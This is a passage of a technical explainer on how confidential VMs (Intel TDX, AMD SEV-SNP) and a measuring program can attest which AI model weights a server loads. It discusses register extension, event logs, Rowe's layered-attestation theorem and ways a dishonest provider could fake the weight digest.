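# The chain of trust behind programs that measure AI models inside a confidential virtual machine

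## What hardware attestation leaves out and what a measuring agent adds

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. Processor makers build it into confidential virtual machines (confidential VMs), whose memory the processor protects from the host, meaning the physical machine and its hypervisor. Companies that serve AI models are exploring these machines, and a customer who sends a prompt to one may want to know which model is answering. The hardware's evidence does not show this on its own, because it covers what the machine started with, and a model's weights (the learned numbers that distinguish one model from another) are usually loaded afterwards from a disk. One way to close this gap is a measuring agent, an ordinary program (not an AI agent) inside the virtual machine that computes a fingerprint of the weight file and adds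 the fingerprint to the hardware's record.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for AI services of this kind, lists among the customer's requirements a way to confirm that the workload handling the data is the real inference system and not a malicious imitation. That requirement covers the serving software, but the customer also needs to know which model the software has loaded, because a genuine server will load a cheaper compressed copy, or a retrained one, as readily as the model the provider advertises. Regulators may also ask about the model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act as a reason a provider might have to prove facts about a model's accuracy, training or data.

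### The confidential VM and its launch measurement

The software inside a confidential VM is called the guest. The two main designs on server processors, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, both treat the host as a possible attacker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes what such a host can still do. It cannot read the guest's memory, or change it without detection, but it can pause the guest, copy its encrypted state, move it to another machine or refuse to run it. It also controls every device the guest communicates with, including the disk, so when the guest reads a file from an unprotected disk, the host can supply any bytes it chooses.

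The host also builds the guest, so the processor takes a launch measurement, which is a digest of the guest's initial contents taken before the guest runs. A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The function used here, SHA-384, turns an input of any size into 48 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same output. On AMD machines, a security processor on the chip builds the measurement one page of initial memory at a time, hashing together the digest so far, the digest of the new page, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final value. On Intel machines, a trusted software component called the TDX module does the equivalent work and stores the result in a register called MRTD, which stays fixed for the life of the virtual machine.

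What the launch measurement covers depends on how the operator starts the guest. In the typical AMD launch that Asad and colleagues describe, it covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel command line and the processor's initial state. On Google Cloud's TDX machines, the launch measurement (MRTD) covers only the virtual firmware, according to the company's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

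### Measurement registers and the event log

Anything that the guest loads later needs somewhere else to go. TDX provides four measurement registers for the purpose, called RTMRs. A TPM, the security chip found in most PCs, has similar ones called PCRs. Software can read such a register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. All it can do is extend it, which replaces the old value R_old with a hash of that value joined to a new digest d:

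R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ d)

The double bar means that the two strings of bytes stand end to end. Suppose that a register starts at a known value R₀ and that the guest records two different digests, first a and then b:

R₁ = SHA-384(R₀ ‖ a)

R₂ = SHA-384(R₁ ‖ b) = SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ a) ‖ b)

Recording b before a gives SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ b) ‖ a). The input to the outer hash now ends in a instead of b, so the two results could match only if there were a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same SHA-384 output. The register therefore fixes the order of the entries as well as their content.

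Removing an entry is hard for the same reason. To hide a, an attacker inside the guest would need the register to hold SHA-384(R₀ ‖ b), as if only b had been added. But the attacker can only extend the register again, starting from R₂. A single extend would work only with a digest x for which SHA-384(R₂ ‖ x) equals SHA-384(R₀ ‖ b), which is a collision because R₂ is not R₀. A longer run of extends would also have to end in a collision or else return the register to R₀.

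The register holds 48 bytes however many entries went into it, and nobody can recover a and b from R₂. So the guest keeps an event log, which lists the digests with a description of each. The log can be an ordinary, unprotected file. Anyone who has it can replay it by starting from R₀, extending by each listed digest in turn, and comparing the result with the real register. If somebody has deleted a from the log, the replay produces SHA-384(R₀ ‖ b), which doesn't match the register. However, the replay can't detect a change to a description that no digest covers.

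The log also makes policies easier to write. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* warns that a software update, or even a change in the order of events, alters a register's final value, so it is awkward to base a policy on that value. If replaying the log reproduces that value, a verifier can look for the one entry it needs.

SEV-SNP hardware has a single launch register and, unlike TDX, no extendable ones. This matters to a measuring agent because measurements made after launch usually go to a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the TPM chip. On Google Cloud, the host's hypervisor manages the virtual TPM, so Google classes its contents as attested by software, while it classes the TDX registers as attested by hardware. Asad and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement in which the virtual TPM runs inside the guest, at a privilege level that the guest's own kernel cannot reach.

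### The attestation report and the verifier

An outsider learns the register values from an attestation report, a signed statement that TDX and TPM documents call a quote. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) lists the contents of a TDX quote: MRTD, the four RTMRs, 64 bytes that the guest can fill with any data, and a signature. The signing key's certificate leads back to secrets that are fused into the processor and inaccessible to the host. An AMD report contains the launch measurement and also has a 64-byte field for the guest to fill.

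A customer can send a random number and ask for it back in those 64 bytes, which proves that the report is fresh. The guest can also include the digest of the public key that it uses for encrypted connections. The customer then knows that the connection ends inside the machine that the report describes, and not at another machine presenting the same report.

The verifier, which may be the customer's own software or a service the customer trusts, judges the report. It first checks the signature and the certificates, but Asad and colleagues stress that these checks prove only that the report came from genuine hardware. The verifier still has to compare each measurement with a reference value, a digest already known to be good. For firmware and a kernel, somebody must build the software so that every build produces identical bytes, and compute the expected launch measurement in advance. The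 reference value for weights is easier to get, since anyone with a trustworthy copy of the file can hash it.

All of this assumes that the hardware is sound, which has proved false at least once. Researchers chained firmware flaws on first-generation SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret from which the signing keys are derived. With that secret, they could forge attestation reports for those processors. AMD has since patched the flaw that gave them initial access.

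### Why the launch measurement omits the weights

According to the September 2025 edition of Intel's base specification for the TDX module, the initial pages typically hold the virtual BIOS and some empty space for it to work in. Most of the guest's code and data is loaded later, and the guest can extend the run-time registers to account for it. Asad and colleagues report that AMD's launch measurement similarly omits file systems mounted from disk, code fetched over the network and anything that changes while the guest runs. On both platforms, the launch measurement almost always omits the model's weights.

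Hardware attestation leaves out a model's weights partly because of their size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. To include it in an AMD launch measurement, the host would have to load the whole file into the guest's initial memory. The security processor, a small microcontroller that AMD keeps out of the path of ordinary computation, would have to hash about 34 million 4 KB pages before the guest ran its first instruction.

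The other reason is a deliberate design choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the measured program be a generic loader, not tied to any particular model, which fetches encrypted weights from outside storage and obtains the key after proving its identity. One such program can serve many models and need not change often. This design is sensible, but it creates a problem for the customer, because two guests can have identical launch measurements and boot records while serving different models. A deployer who wants to rule this out can commit to one set of weights at launch, for instance with dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks every block read from a read-only disk against one root hash. With the measuring agent, the choice of model instead stays open until run time, and the agent records which model was chosen.

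### A measuring agent at work

Take a provider that runs a TDX guest on a cloud company's machine and offers customers that 70-billion-parameter model. The guest contains firmware, a Linux kernel, an initial file system, a measuring agent and an inference server, which is the program that runs the model and answers requests. The server includes the loader, the code that reads weights into memory, and the agent is a separate program. The 140 GB weight file lies on a disk that the host controls. (A model of this size would also need graphics processors. These can produce attestation evidence of their own, and Chantasantitam and colleagues include the token from an NVIDIA H100 in theirs.)

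If everyone is honest, events run as follows.

1. The host starts the guest. The TDX module measures the firmware into MRTD, and the boot stages that follow leave their digests in the run-time registers, so that the record already describes the agent by the time it starts.
2. The agent reads the weight file from the disk into protected memory, piece by piece, and hashes it. The result is a 48-byte digest, w. At one gigabyte a second this takes two minutes and twenty seconds.
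3. The agent extends a register by w. On Google Cloud the natural choice is the fourth, RTMR[3], which the company leaves to the user's own software.
4. The agent adds w to the event log, with a note that it belongs to the weight file.
5. The agent lets the inference server load the file, and the server begins to take requests.
6. A customer's verifier sends a random number and receives a quote and the log. It checks the signature and the boot measurements, replays the log, finds w and compares it with the digest of the model that the provider advertises.

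The third step is simple in practice. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel has presented each TDX register as a file, and a program extends the register by writing 48 bytes to that file (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). In *tsm-mr*, the patch series behind this interface, Xing (2025) gives the similar example of recording the measurement of a container image (a packaged application) before running it. The third step does the same for weights, recording their measurement before they are used.

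Chantasantitam and colleagues put their measurements in the quote's 64-byte field instead of a register, which suits their purpose of attesting single operations such as one fine-tuning run. A register has an advantage for a server that stays up for weeks, because each entry affects every later quote, while the guest must fill the 64-byte field anew for each quote. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup, then signs the digest and a fresh number together with a key that belongs to the protected environment. In all three designs, software inside the guest computes the digest of the weights, and the hardware protects that software and attests to the machine it runs in.

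The measurement of the weight file is weaker evidence than the launch measurement because the hardware doesn't compute it. At launch, the security processor or the TDX module hashes the guest's initial pages itself, but for the weight file the hardware only records whatever digest the guest supplies. In Intel's open-source firmware code, for example, the function that extends an RTMR takes the data, its length (which must be 48 bytes) and the register number, but not the file that the digest is supposed to describe. The guest could therefore extend the register with a digest copied from the model publisher's web page instead of one the agent computed from the disk, and the signature on the quote would be equally valid.

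## What must be corrupted for a false measurement to pass

Suppose that the provider advertises model A, the 70-billion-parameter model of the example, but would rather serve model B, a smaller one that costs less to run. It writes a program that extends RTMR[3] with A's published digest, w_A, and then loads B. On an honest machine, the agent's entry takes the register from its starting value R₀ to

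R₁ = SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_A)

On the dishonest machine, the program never reads A's file, but it passes the same 48 bytes to the same function, so the register again ends at SHA-384(R₀ ‖ w_A), which does not depend on B. The event logs also match, because the log entry holds only w_A and a note, and the dishonest program can write the same note. So far, the provider has not needed to find a hash collision or forge a signature.

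A verifier who looks only at this register and its log therefore can't tell the two machines apart. The evidence depends on the digest a program reports, not on the bytes it loads, so any rule that accepts the honest machine on this evidence also accepts the dishonest one. A longer digest or a more detailed log would not help, because the dishonest program could supply those too. A fresh random number would not help either, because the hardware signs it on both machines.

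Any difference has to appear elsewhere in the quote, in the launch measurement and the registers that describe the boot. Those values identify the software that supplied w_A. If the verifier recognises that software and knows that it always hashes the file before extending the register, then w_A becomes evidence about the file. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which an open-source inference server loads secret weights inside a confidential VM. The launch measurement covers part of the software, and the rest appears in a log from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a Linux kernel feature that hashes files when programs open or run them. The server then hashes its own weights and adds the digest to the evidence. The verifier's only reason to believe the digest is that it can read the server's source code and check that the server does this.

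### Where the false digest can come from

The simplest attack is to replace the agent, as the provider did above. The replacement has a different digest from the genuine agent, so a boot record that covers the agent will expose it, provided that the verifier's reference value is right. Imamura proposes building software inside a protected machine so that the hardware can attest to the build, but warns that a malicious build tool would defeat the guarantee even if the hardware had measured the tool. The reference value would then match a faulty program, and every later comparison would succeed. Imamura therefore requires build tools that anyone can inspect.

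A second possibility is that the agent is genuine but the kernel beneath it is corrupt. To read a file, the agent requests its contents from the kernel, which copies them into the agent's memory. A corrupt kernel can give the bytes of A to the agent and the bytes of B to the loader. The agent then hashes the bytes it received and gets w_A, and an inspection of its code would find nothing wrong.

A confidential VM does little to stop this, because it protects the guest from the host, not the guest's programs from one another. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that Linux inside such a machine is as vulnerable to malicious inputs and rootkits (hostile code hidden in the kernel) as Linux anywhere else. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), who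 also wrote *PAL\*M*, assume that an attacker who gets code running anywhere in the guest can alter any unprotected code or data there. They add that run-time vulnerabilities are common in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, so the attacker may be able to get in through the inference server.

The loader can also use different bytes from those the agent hashed, even when the agent and the kernel are both genuine. If the agent and the loader each read the weight file from the host's disk, the host can supply one version to the agent and another to the loader. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam and colleagues give the practical rule that a program must measure data in outside storage at the moment of use, because the host could change it at any time, whereas data that stays in protected memory needs only one measurement.

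An attacker inside the guest could still switch models by replacing the weights in protected memory after the agent has hashed them. A machine that holds several models also needs a router, the code that decides which model answers a request. In their later paper, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work in which attackers manipulated routing decisions without changing any model or code. Every digest in the log could then be correct even if the smaller model answered the request.

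### Rowe's model of measurement and dependence

To work out what an attacker has to corrupt in a given system, it helps to write down what each measurement depends on. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, supplies a mathematical model for this. Rowe works at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. His model treats a system as a set of objects, such as programs and files, with two relations between them:

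- M(x, y), the "measures" relation, holds when x can measure y.
- C(x, y), the "context" relation, holds when x helps to provide the clean environment that y needs while it runs. A kernel is context for the programs that run on it.

One object is the root of trust for measurement, or rtm. Nothing measures it, and a chain of measurements leads from it to every other object. Rowe also requires that the relations contain no cycles, so no object depends on itself, even indirectly.

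For any object o, Rowe then defines the set

D¹(o) = M⁻¹(o) ∪ C⁻¹(M⁻¹(o))

Here M⁻¹(o) is the set of objects that can measure o, and C⁻¹(M⁻¹(o)) is the set of objects that provide context for those measurers. D¹(o) contains both sets, and every object in it has to be sound before anyone should believe a measurement of o. Applying the definition twice gives D²(o) = D¹(D¹(o)), which is one layer further down.

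The adversary in this model can corrupt any object except the rtm at any time, and can also repair an object to hide the corruption. Rowe excludes the rtm because no measurement would mean anything if the rtm were corrupt, but he doesn't claim that it is incorruptible.

The model also needs an assumption about accuracy, which Rowe's shorter paper, *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement*, states most clearly. If an object is corrupt but its measurer and the measurer's context are sound, the measurement always gives a bad result. If the measurer or any of its context is corrupt, the result always looks good. The first rule favors the defender, and the second favors the adversary. Rowe admits that real measurements are less exact, since a hash can flag a harmless change, and a check that examines only part of a program's data can miss a harmful one. The first rule is close to true for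 weight files because any change to the bytes changes the digest, although saving the same numbers in another file format changes it too.

Rowe's main example is a company that admits a computer to its network only after a virus scan. The virus checker, vc, scans the rest of the system, sys, and runs on a kernel, ker. Program A₁ checks the virus checker, and program A₂ checks the kernel. The rtm measured A₁ and A₂ at boot. This gives D¹(sys) = {vc, ker} and D²(sys) = {A₁, A₂}. If an adversary has installed malware in sys, then vc or ker must be corrupt while the scan runs for it to come back clean.

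Suppose first that A₁ and A₂ do their checks before the scan. If the adversary corrupts the virus checker before A₁ checks it, A₁ will detect the corruption. To avoid detection, the adversary has to corrupt it during the attestation, in the short interval between A₁'s check and the scan.

Suppose that the scan comes before A₁'s check. The adversary can corrupt the virus checker weeks in advance so that it returns a clean result. After the scan, the adversary restores the original virus checker, and A₁ finds nothing wrong. The company receives the same good results as before. Only the repair has to be done quickly, and Rowe suspects that it is easier than the original corruption. Running the scan before A₂'s check creates a similar opening, because a corrupt kernel can hide the malware's directory from an uncorrupted virus checker, and the adversary can repair the kernel before A₂ checks it.

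### The "recent or deep" theorem

Rowe's theorem generalises the lesson that a system should measure its lower layers first. He calls a measurement of a target t "well-supported" if the rtm makes it, or if every object in D¹(t) has already been the target of an earlier measurement. The theorem concerns a well-supported measurement e that some object other than the rtm makes. Suppose that no measurement in the whole run gives a bad result, and yet t is corrupt at the moment of e. Then at least one of these statements is true:

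1. The adversary corrupted some object in D¹(t) after an earlier measurement of that object and before e. This is the "recent" corruption.
2. The adversary corrupted some object in D²(t) before e. This is the "deep" corruption.

The proof starts from a corrupt target whose result looked good. By the accuracy assumption, some object o in D¹(t) was then corrupt at e. Because e is well-supported, there was an earlier measurement e′ of o. If o was sound at e′, somebody must have corrupted it between e′ and e, which is a recent corruption. If o was already corrupt at e′, then e′ should have given a bad result, but by hypothesis it didn't. By the accuracy assumption, the measurer of o, or something in that measurer's context, was therefore corrupt at e′. Those objects belong to D²(t), so this is a deep corruption.

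For the company's virus scan, the theorem leaves four ways to hide the malware. The adversary can corrupt the virus checker after A₁ has checked it, or the kernel after A₂ has checked it. Otherwise, the adversary has to corrupt A₁ so that A₁ passes a corrupt virus checker, or A₂ so that A₂ passes a corrupt kernel. In Rowe's illustration, A₁ and A₂ run in their own virtual machine, so the adversary has to break out of the machine containing the malware to corrupt them.

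The theorem describes the difficulty of an attack but does not rule one out. Rowe gives two conditions under which an attack is hard. Deeper objects must be harder to corrupt than shallow ones, and the upper-layer measurements must happen after the verifier has started the attestation, typically by sending a random number. The theorem also assumes that the verifier has the true order of the measurements, which a register shared by several programs does not always prove.

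### The theorem applied to model weights

In the running example, the target t is the set of weights. It counts as corrupt if it is anything other than model A. The agent measures the weights, and the kernel is the agent's context, so

D¹(weights) = {agent, kernel}

As a small example, suppose the firmware measures both the kernel and the agent at boot, and the TDX module serves as the rtm and measures the firmware. Then D²(weights) = {firmware}. The measurements run from the bottom up, and the theorem applies. If all the values in the quote are right but the agent's target was a different model, then somebody either corrupted the firmware or corrupted the kernel or agent after the firmware had measured it.

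If the provider swaps the agent before boot, the firmware records the wrong digest unless the provider corrupts the firmware too. Because the TDX module has measured the firmware accurately, the provider would have to corrupt it after that measurement. A provider who doesn't tamper with the boot process has to attack the agent or the kernel while it is running.

How hard this corruption is depends on how much time the attacker has. If the agent hashes the weights a few minutes after boot, before the inference server has accepted its first request, an attacker has had little opportunity to reach the kernel. Suppose the provider then changes the model's behaviour on day 30 by installing an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works together with the original ones. The agent, running since boot, hashes the adapter and extends the register. The measurement is still well-supported and the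 theorem still holds, but a "recent" corruption could have happened at any time in the past 30 days, while the guest was handling input from strangers.

The customer can't see the problem in the new entry. A random number sent on day 30 proves that the quote is fresh, but the measurements of the agent and kernel inside it are a month old. Rowe's second condition fails because the agent was checked long before the verifier made its request. A complete attestation in the system that Thomas and colleagues built takes 5.48 seconds on average, and 30 days is more than 470,000 times as long. The provider could shorten the interval by restarting the guest for each new adapter, or by having sound software check the running kernel and agent again just before the agent hashes the file.

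*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids late hashing by computing a single digest at startup that covers both the base model and the adapter. Hashing earlier leaves less time between boot and hashing, but more between hashing and use. If an attacker overwrites the weights in memory on day 10, the startup digest was correct when computed but no longer matches them. Rowe's theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns the target's state at the moment of measurement. Rowe does warn about the gap between measurement and use, which security engineers call a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, and recommends keeping it short.

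The theorem also does not cover a host that gives the agent one file and the loader another. It assumes a measurement that looked good although its target was corrupt, but here the agent receives file A, hashes it and correctly reports w_A. The agent, kernel and firmware are all uncorrupted. The loader receives the wrong bytes, but it is not in D¹(weights) or D²(weights) because it neither measures the weights nor provides context for the agent. Measuring the lower layers more often, or in a better order, would therefore not help. The guest has to ensure that the loader uses the bytes the agent hashed, for example by hashing and loading a single copy in protected memory.

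### When start-up code forges its own measurement

Rowe's model leaves out a corrupt root, but ordinary PCs have had that problem. On older machines the root of trust for measurement was part of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. It measured the BIOS and sent the result to the TPM, so the firmware was in effect measuring itself. *BIOS Chronomancy*, by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, showed that on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop, a 51-byte change to the measuring code was enough to make it send a forged measurement indicating that the BIOS was in its original state.

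The TPM worked correctly throughout, storing the value it received and signing it on request. In a talk on the work, Butterworth (2013) called the signed false measurement "the root of misplaced trust". The problem extended beyond Dell, since every root of trust of this kind the team had seen was in firmware that an attacker might rewrite. Reinstalling clean firmware did not always remove the malicious code.

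The team addressed this by timing the measurement. They moved an existing open-source method into the laptop's BIOS, where the measuring code checks itself. Xeno Kovah, a member of the team, explained to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that code that tries to fake the check takes longer to finish than unmodified code. The new version detected the malicious code that the old one had missed.

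In a confidential VM, the launch measurement covers the guest's firmware, so the firmware doesn't have to supply its own measurement. After launch, though, an RTMR accepts a digest from the agent much as the laptop's TPM accepted one from the BIOS.

### Testing the principle on a working system

Rowe noted in 2016 that real systems often violate his rule against cycles, because few properly isolate the measurer from its target. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, which he co-wrote and which was published in March 2026, describes a complete system and where it breaks the rule. The system is a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs accept, rewrite, filter and forward each message. The verifier needs evidence that no message can skip a stage, and that each stage runs the right program with the right configuration file. Although this is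 not an AI system, it has the same problem as the measuring agent, because ordinary Linux programs have to produce believable evidence about files and other programs.

Thomas and colleagues sum up their design in five maxims, all of which bear on a measuring agent:

1. Restrict interactions, so that the property in question depends on a small part of the system that a verifier can measure. The researchers did this with SELinux, a Linux feature that controls which programs may touch which files and that binds even an administrator. In the AI example, few programs should be able to write to the agent or to its copy of the weights.
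2. Check long-lived programs again if they handle untrusted input, or use short-lived programs that handle one input each. An inference server that runs for weeks belongs to the first group. The agent could belong to the second if the guest started a new copy for every file.
3. Do not let attestation depend on a secret that a brief corruption could expose. An attacker who copies a signing key can go on using it after repairing the damage. The key that signs a TDX quote stays outside the guest, but a guest that signs weight digests with a key in its own memory takes this risk.
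4. Make sure that the evidence shows it came from the genuine attestation software after a trustworthy boot. Otherwise an attacker could produce it "by mere assertion rather than by actual measurement", as the dishonest provider does with w_A.
5. Avoid cycles of dependence, and measure lower layers before the layers that rely on them. This is Rowe's theorem turned into a design rule.

The assumed adversary can log in as an administrator, replace files in many parts of the system and send any message over the network. It can start the machine in a state of its choice, although the TPM's registers will then differ from the expected values. It can also corrupt the running kernel and restore it quickly. But it can't alter the hardware or the start-up firmware, and it can't bypass the SELinux policy without first corrupting the kernel.

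Thomas and colleagues exclude two further kinds of adversary. One is fast enough to corrupt a component during an attestation and can time its attack to do so. The other, which they call "attestation-attuned", builds its attack around two known weaknesses of the design. The first is that a corrupt kernel could read the secret that controls access to the signing key, contrary to the third maxim. The second is that two of the checks depend on each other. A tool called LKIM checks the running kernel but gets its information from that same kernel, while IMA, which is part of the kernel, checks LKIM's program file before it runs. The researchers accepted both weaknesses because of the limits of current Linux kernels.

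To test the measurements, the researchers first booted the machine in a known good state and recorded the expected values. They then altered each measured part of the boot in turn, and the TPM blocked access to the signing key every time. When they loaded a ready-made hostile module into the kernel, the next LKIM check detected it. They also replaced each of the email system's programs and configuration files with a malicious version. The attestation detected every replacement they left in place, and IMA blocked the altered programs from launching. IMA also blocked attempts to replace the attestation software. The researchers argued that the verifier would reject replayed or forged evidence, but they did not test those attacks.

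In one test, they showed that a corrupt kernel can switch IMA off. An attacker could then replace LKIM with a dummy that always returns an acceptable result, another example of the dishonest program described at the start of this section. The adversary model excludes this attack because only an attestation-attuned adversary would mount it.

The tests covered individual measurements, but even accurate measurements can miss a corruption if they happen in the wrong order. If the system hashed a configuration file first and checked the kernel last, an adversary with a corrupt kernel could swap in a bad file after the hash and repair the kernel before the check. To look for such openings, Thomas and colleagues wrote their protocol in Copland, a language for specifying which measurements happen where and in what order. A program then searched for every way to insert corruptions and repairs into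 the sequence so that a corrupt component would pass. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) also builds on Copland.

With no limits on the adversary, the search found successful attacks, as the researchers expected. They then added restrictions one at a time to match their adversary model:

- The start-up firmware stays sound.
- Nobody changes the SELinux or IMA policy without corrupting the kernel first.
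- Corruptions happen before boot or between boot and the attestation, but not during either.
- LKIM does not depend on the kernel for its information.
- The adversary corrupts at most one of LKIM and the kernel between boot and the attestation.

Under all of these restrictions, the search found no attacks. The last two remove the attestation-attuned adversary. Thomas and colleagues report that relaxing any part of the adversary model makes an attack possible again, so the result depends on every assumption. The third restriction is the hardest to apply to an AI service, because it rules out the fast corruptions that Rowe's theorem still allows. That is a reasonable assumption when an attestation takes a few seconds, but not when a provider started its agent at boot last month and never checks it again.

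The system added little overhead. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a software imitation of a TPM and repeated the attestation every 15 seconds. Over ten minutes, the email system handled 82,956 messages with attestation and 84,060 without, a loss of 1.3%. In other benchmarks, creating processes became 4.3% slower and compiling the Linux kernel 2.3% slower. An average attestation took 5.48 seconds, of which LKIM's check of the kernel took 5.05.

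These figures suggest that frequent checks of the agent and the kernel would be practical, but they don't cover any file nearly as large as a set of model weights. The agent in the example needs more than two minutes to hash its weight file, so it could not repeat that measurement every 15 seconds.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch, but did not implement, a version for confidential VMs that use AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP divides a guest's memory between four privilege levels, from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The kernel would run at level 2 and LKIM at level 3, with permission to read but not change the kernel's memory. Software at level 0 would keep the kernel out of LKIM's memory. A corrupt kernel could then neither feed LKIM false information nor alter its findings, which would break the cycle. A virtual TPM at level 1 would hold the signing keys where the kernel could not read them. If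 the design worked as described, the researchers would no longer need to exclude attestation-attuned adversaries.

A provider with a TDX guest, as in the running example, could not copy this design directly, because the privilege levels are a feature of AMD's hardware. Other researchers have divided up a TDX guest with an Intel feature called protection keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention that work but chose to rely on neither feature. They put their own monitoring code in the guest's virtual firmware so that their design could work on processors from several makers.

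## How boot measurements come to cover the agent

In the small example above, the firmware measured the kernel and the agent directly. Real guests start in more stages, and the firmware has usually finished before anything reads the agent from a disk. The agent's code therefore has to be recorded through measured boot, in which each stage records the digest of the next stage before running it. Edgeless Systems' *Constellation images* describes a typical sequence for a confidential VM. The firmware measures the bootloader, which measures the kernel, the kernel command line and the initial file system. The initial file system, a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory, then opens the main disk.

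Each stage must measure the next before running it. If the provider replaces the kernel, the bootloader records the replacement's digest before it runs, and the replacement can't remove that entry afterwards. A verifier can therefore start from the hardware and check each stage in turn. If the launch measurement matches its reference value, the guest started with the expected firmware. That firmware measures the bootloader accurately, so if the bootloader's digest also matches, the expected bootloader ran. The same reasoning continues up to the agent. If any stage fails to measure the next one, the verifier has no basis for trusting later measurements, including the digest of the weights.

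In many deployments, attestation stops before it reaches the agent. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of four levels of attestation: the processor, the firmware, the guest's kernel, and all the software above the kernel. The agent belongs to the fourth level. The paper reports that deployed systems, in their most basic form, attest mainly the first two.

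### The chain on Intel TDX

According to Google Cloud, its TDX machines divide the measurements among five registers. With an ordinary Linux bootloader, the links are as follows.

1. While the host builds the guest, the TDX module hashes the virtual firmware into MRTD. The firmware runs next.
2. The firmware hashes its configuration into RTMR[0]. This includes the Secure Boot settings and the tables in which the host describes the guest's memory and devices.
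3. The firmware hashes the bootloader into RTMR[1] and runs it.
4. The bootloader hashes the kernel and the kernel command line into RTMR[2] and starts the kernel.
5. RTMR[3] is left for the user's own software, so both the agent's digest and the digest of the weights can go there.

Google's list for the TDX registers doesn't mention the initial file system. In its list for the virtual TPM, PCR 9 covers every file that the bootloader GRUB reads. That should include the initial file system, but on Google's machines the hypervisor manages the virtual TPM. A provider who keeps the agent in the initial file system should therefore find that file system's entry in a TDX event log before relying on the hardware to cover it.

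Each stage must also run the same copy of the next stage that it hashed. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* warns that early-boot software was written for physical machines, where a disk doesn't normally change between two reads. A cloud host can change the disk between hashing and execution. To defend against this, each stage reads the next into memory once, then hashes and runs that copy.

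Other systems use the same registers differently. dstack, an open-source project from Phala Network, runs containers inside TDX guests and boots the kernel without a separate bootloader. Phala's *Attestation fields* and zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, a security review from mid-2025, disagree about where dstack records the initial file system. Phala's *Attestation integration* gives another register allocation for dstack on Google's cloud.

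| Source and system | RTMR0 | RTMR1 | RTMR2 | RTMR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, its own TDX machines | Firmware configuration | Bootloader | Kernel and command line | User's choice |
| Phala, dstack | Virtual hardware | Kernel | Command line and initial file system | Application |
| zkSecurity, dstack | Firmware | Kernel and initial file system | Command line | Application events |
| Phala, dstack on Google Cloud | Kernel and initial file system | Command line | Runtime and start-up scripts | Container configuration, key service and instance ID |

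The first and last rows are hard to reconcile because both describe Google's machines but put the kernel in different registers. An event log from a running machine would show which row is right.

A verifier who computes a reference value for the wrong register will reject a good machine, which is harmless because somebody will notice. Checking too few registers is dangerous because the verifier may accept a machine running the wrong software. For example, Google's list puts the kernel in RTMR[2]. A verifier who relied on that list and checked only RTMR[2] on a dstack machine would be checking the command line and perhaps the initial file system, so the provider could run any kernel. It is safer to compare MRTD and all the boot registers with values computed for the exact image and platform. dstack's dstack-mr tool calculates the expected values on a computer without TDX.

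### Measured direct boot on AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's single hardware register takes no entries after launch, so the hardware's evidence can cover the kernel only if the kernel's digest is in the guest's initial memory. Measured direct boot puts it there in three steps:

1. QEMU, the program on the host that runs the virtual machine, hashes the kernel, the initial file system and the command line with SHA-256. It writes the three digests into a table in a memory page that the firmware reserves for them.
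2. The security processor measures the firmware and this page together as part of the launch measurement.
3. The guest starts. The firmware fetches the kernel, the initial file system and the command line from the host, hashes each one and compares the result with the table. If any digest differs, the firmware stops the boot.

The untrusted host does the first hashing, but it can't use that role to get a corrupt kernel accepted. If it writes the corrupt kernel's digest into the table, the launch measurement changes and the verifier rejects it. If it writes the genuine kernel's digest but supplies the corrupt kernel, the comparison in step 3 fails. The host can't avoid the comparison by using different firmware, because the launch measurement covers the firmware too.

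One 48-byte value then covers everything up to the initial file system, and the verifier needs no event log to interpret it. But any change alters the whole value, so the verifier can't tell a new kernel from a changed command line. The value also depends on the number of virtual processors. On Google's machines, the security processor hashes the initial state of each one separately into the measurement, so the same software needs one reference value for eight virtual processors and another for sixteen.

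Not every cloud offers measured direct boot. On Google's SEV-SNP machines, the launch measurement covers the firmware and the processors' initial state but not the kernel, whose measurement goes into the hypervisor's virtual TPM. In PCR 0, Google records a firmware version number and a code for the type of confidential VM. It leaves out the digest of the firmware file so that routine firmware updates won't disrupt verification.

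On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the firmware can be just as hard to check. In its documentation for Continuum, a confidential AI product, Edgeless Systems says that Azure measures the firmware into virtual TPM registers PCR 0 to 3 and that customers cannot reproduce those values. They can reproduce PCR 4, which covers the bootloader, kernel, initial file system and command line. A customer could therefore recompute the kernel's digest but would have to rely on Azure for the firmware that ran before it.

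### The last link to the agent

Once the kernel is running, there are three common ways to bring the agent under the measurements.

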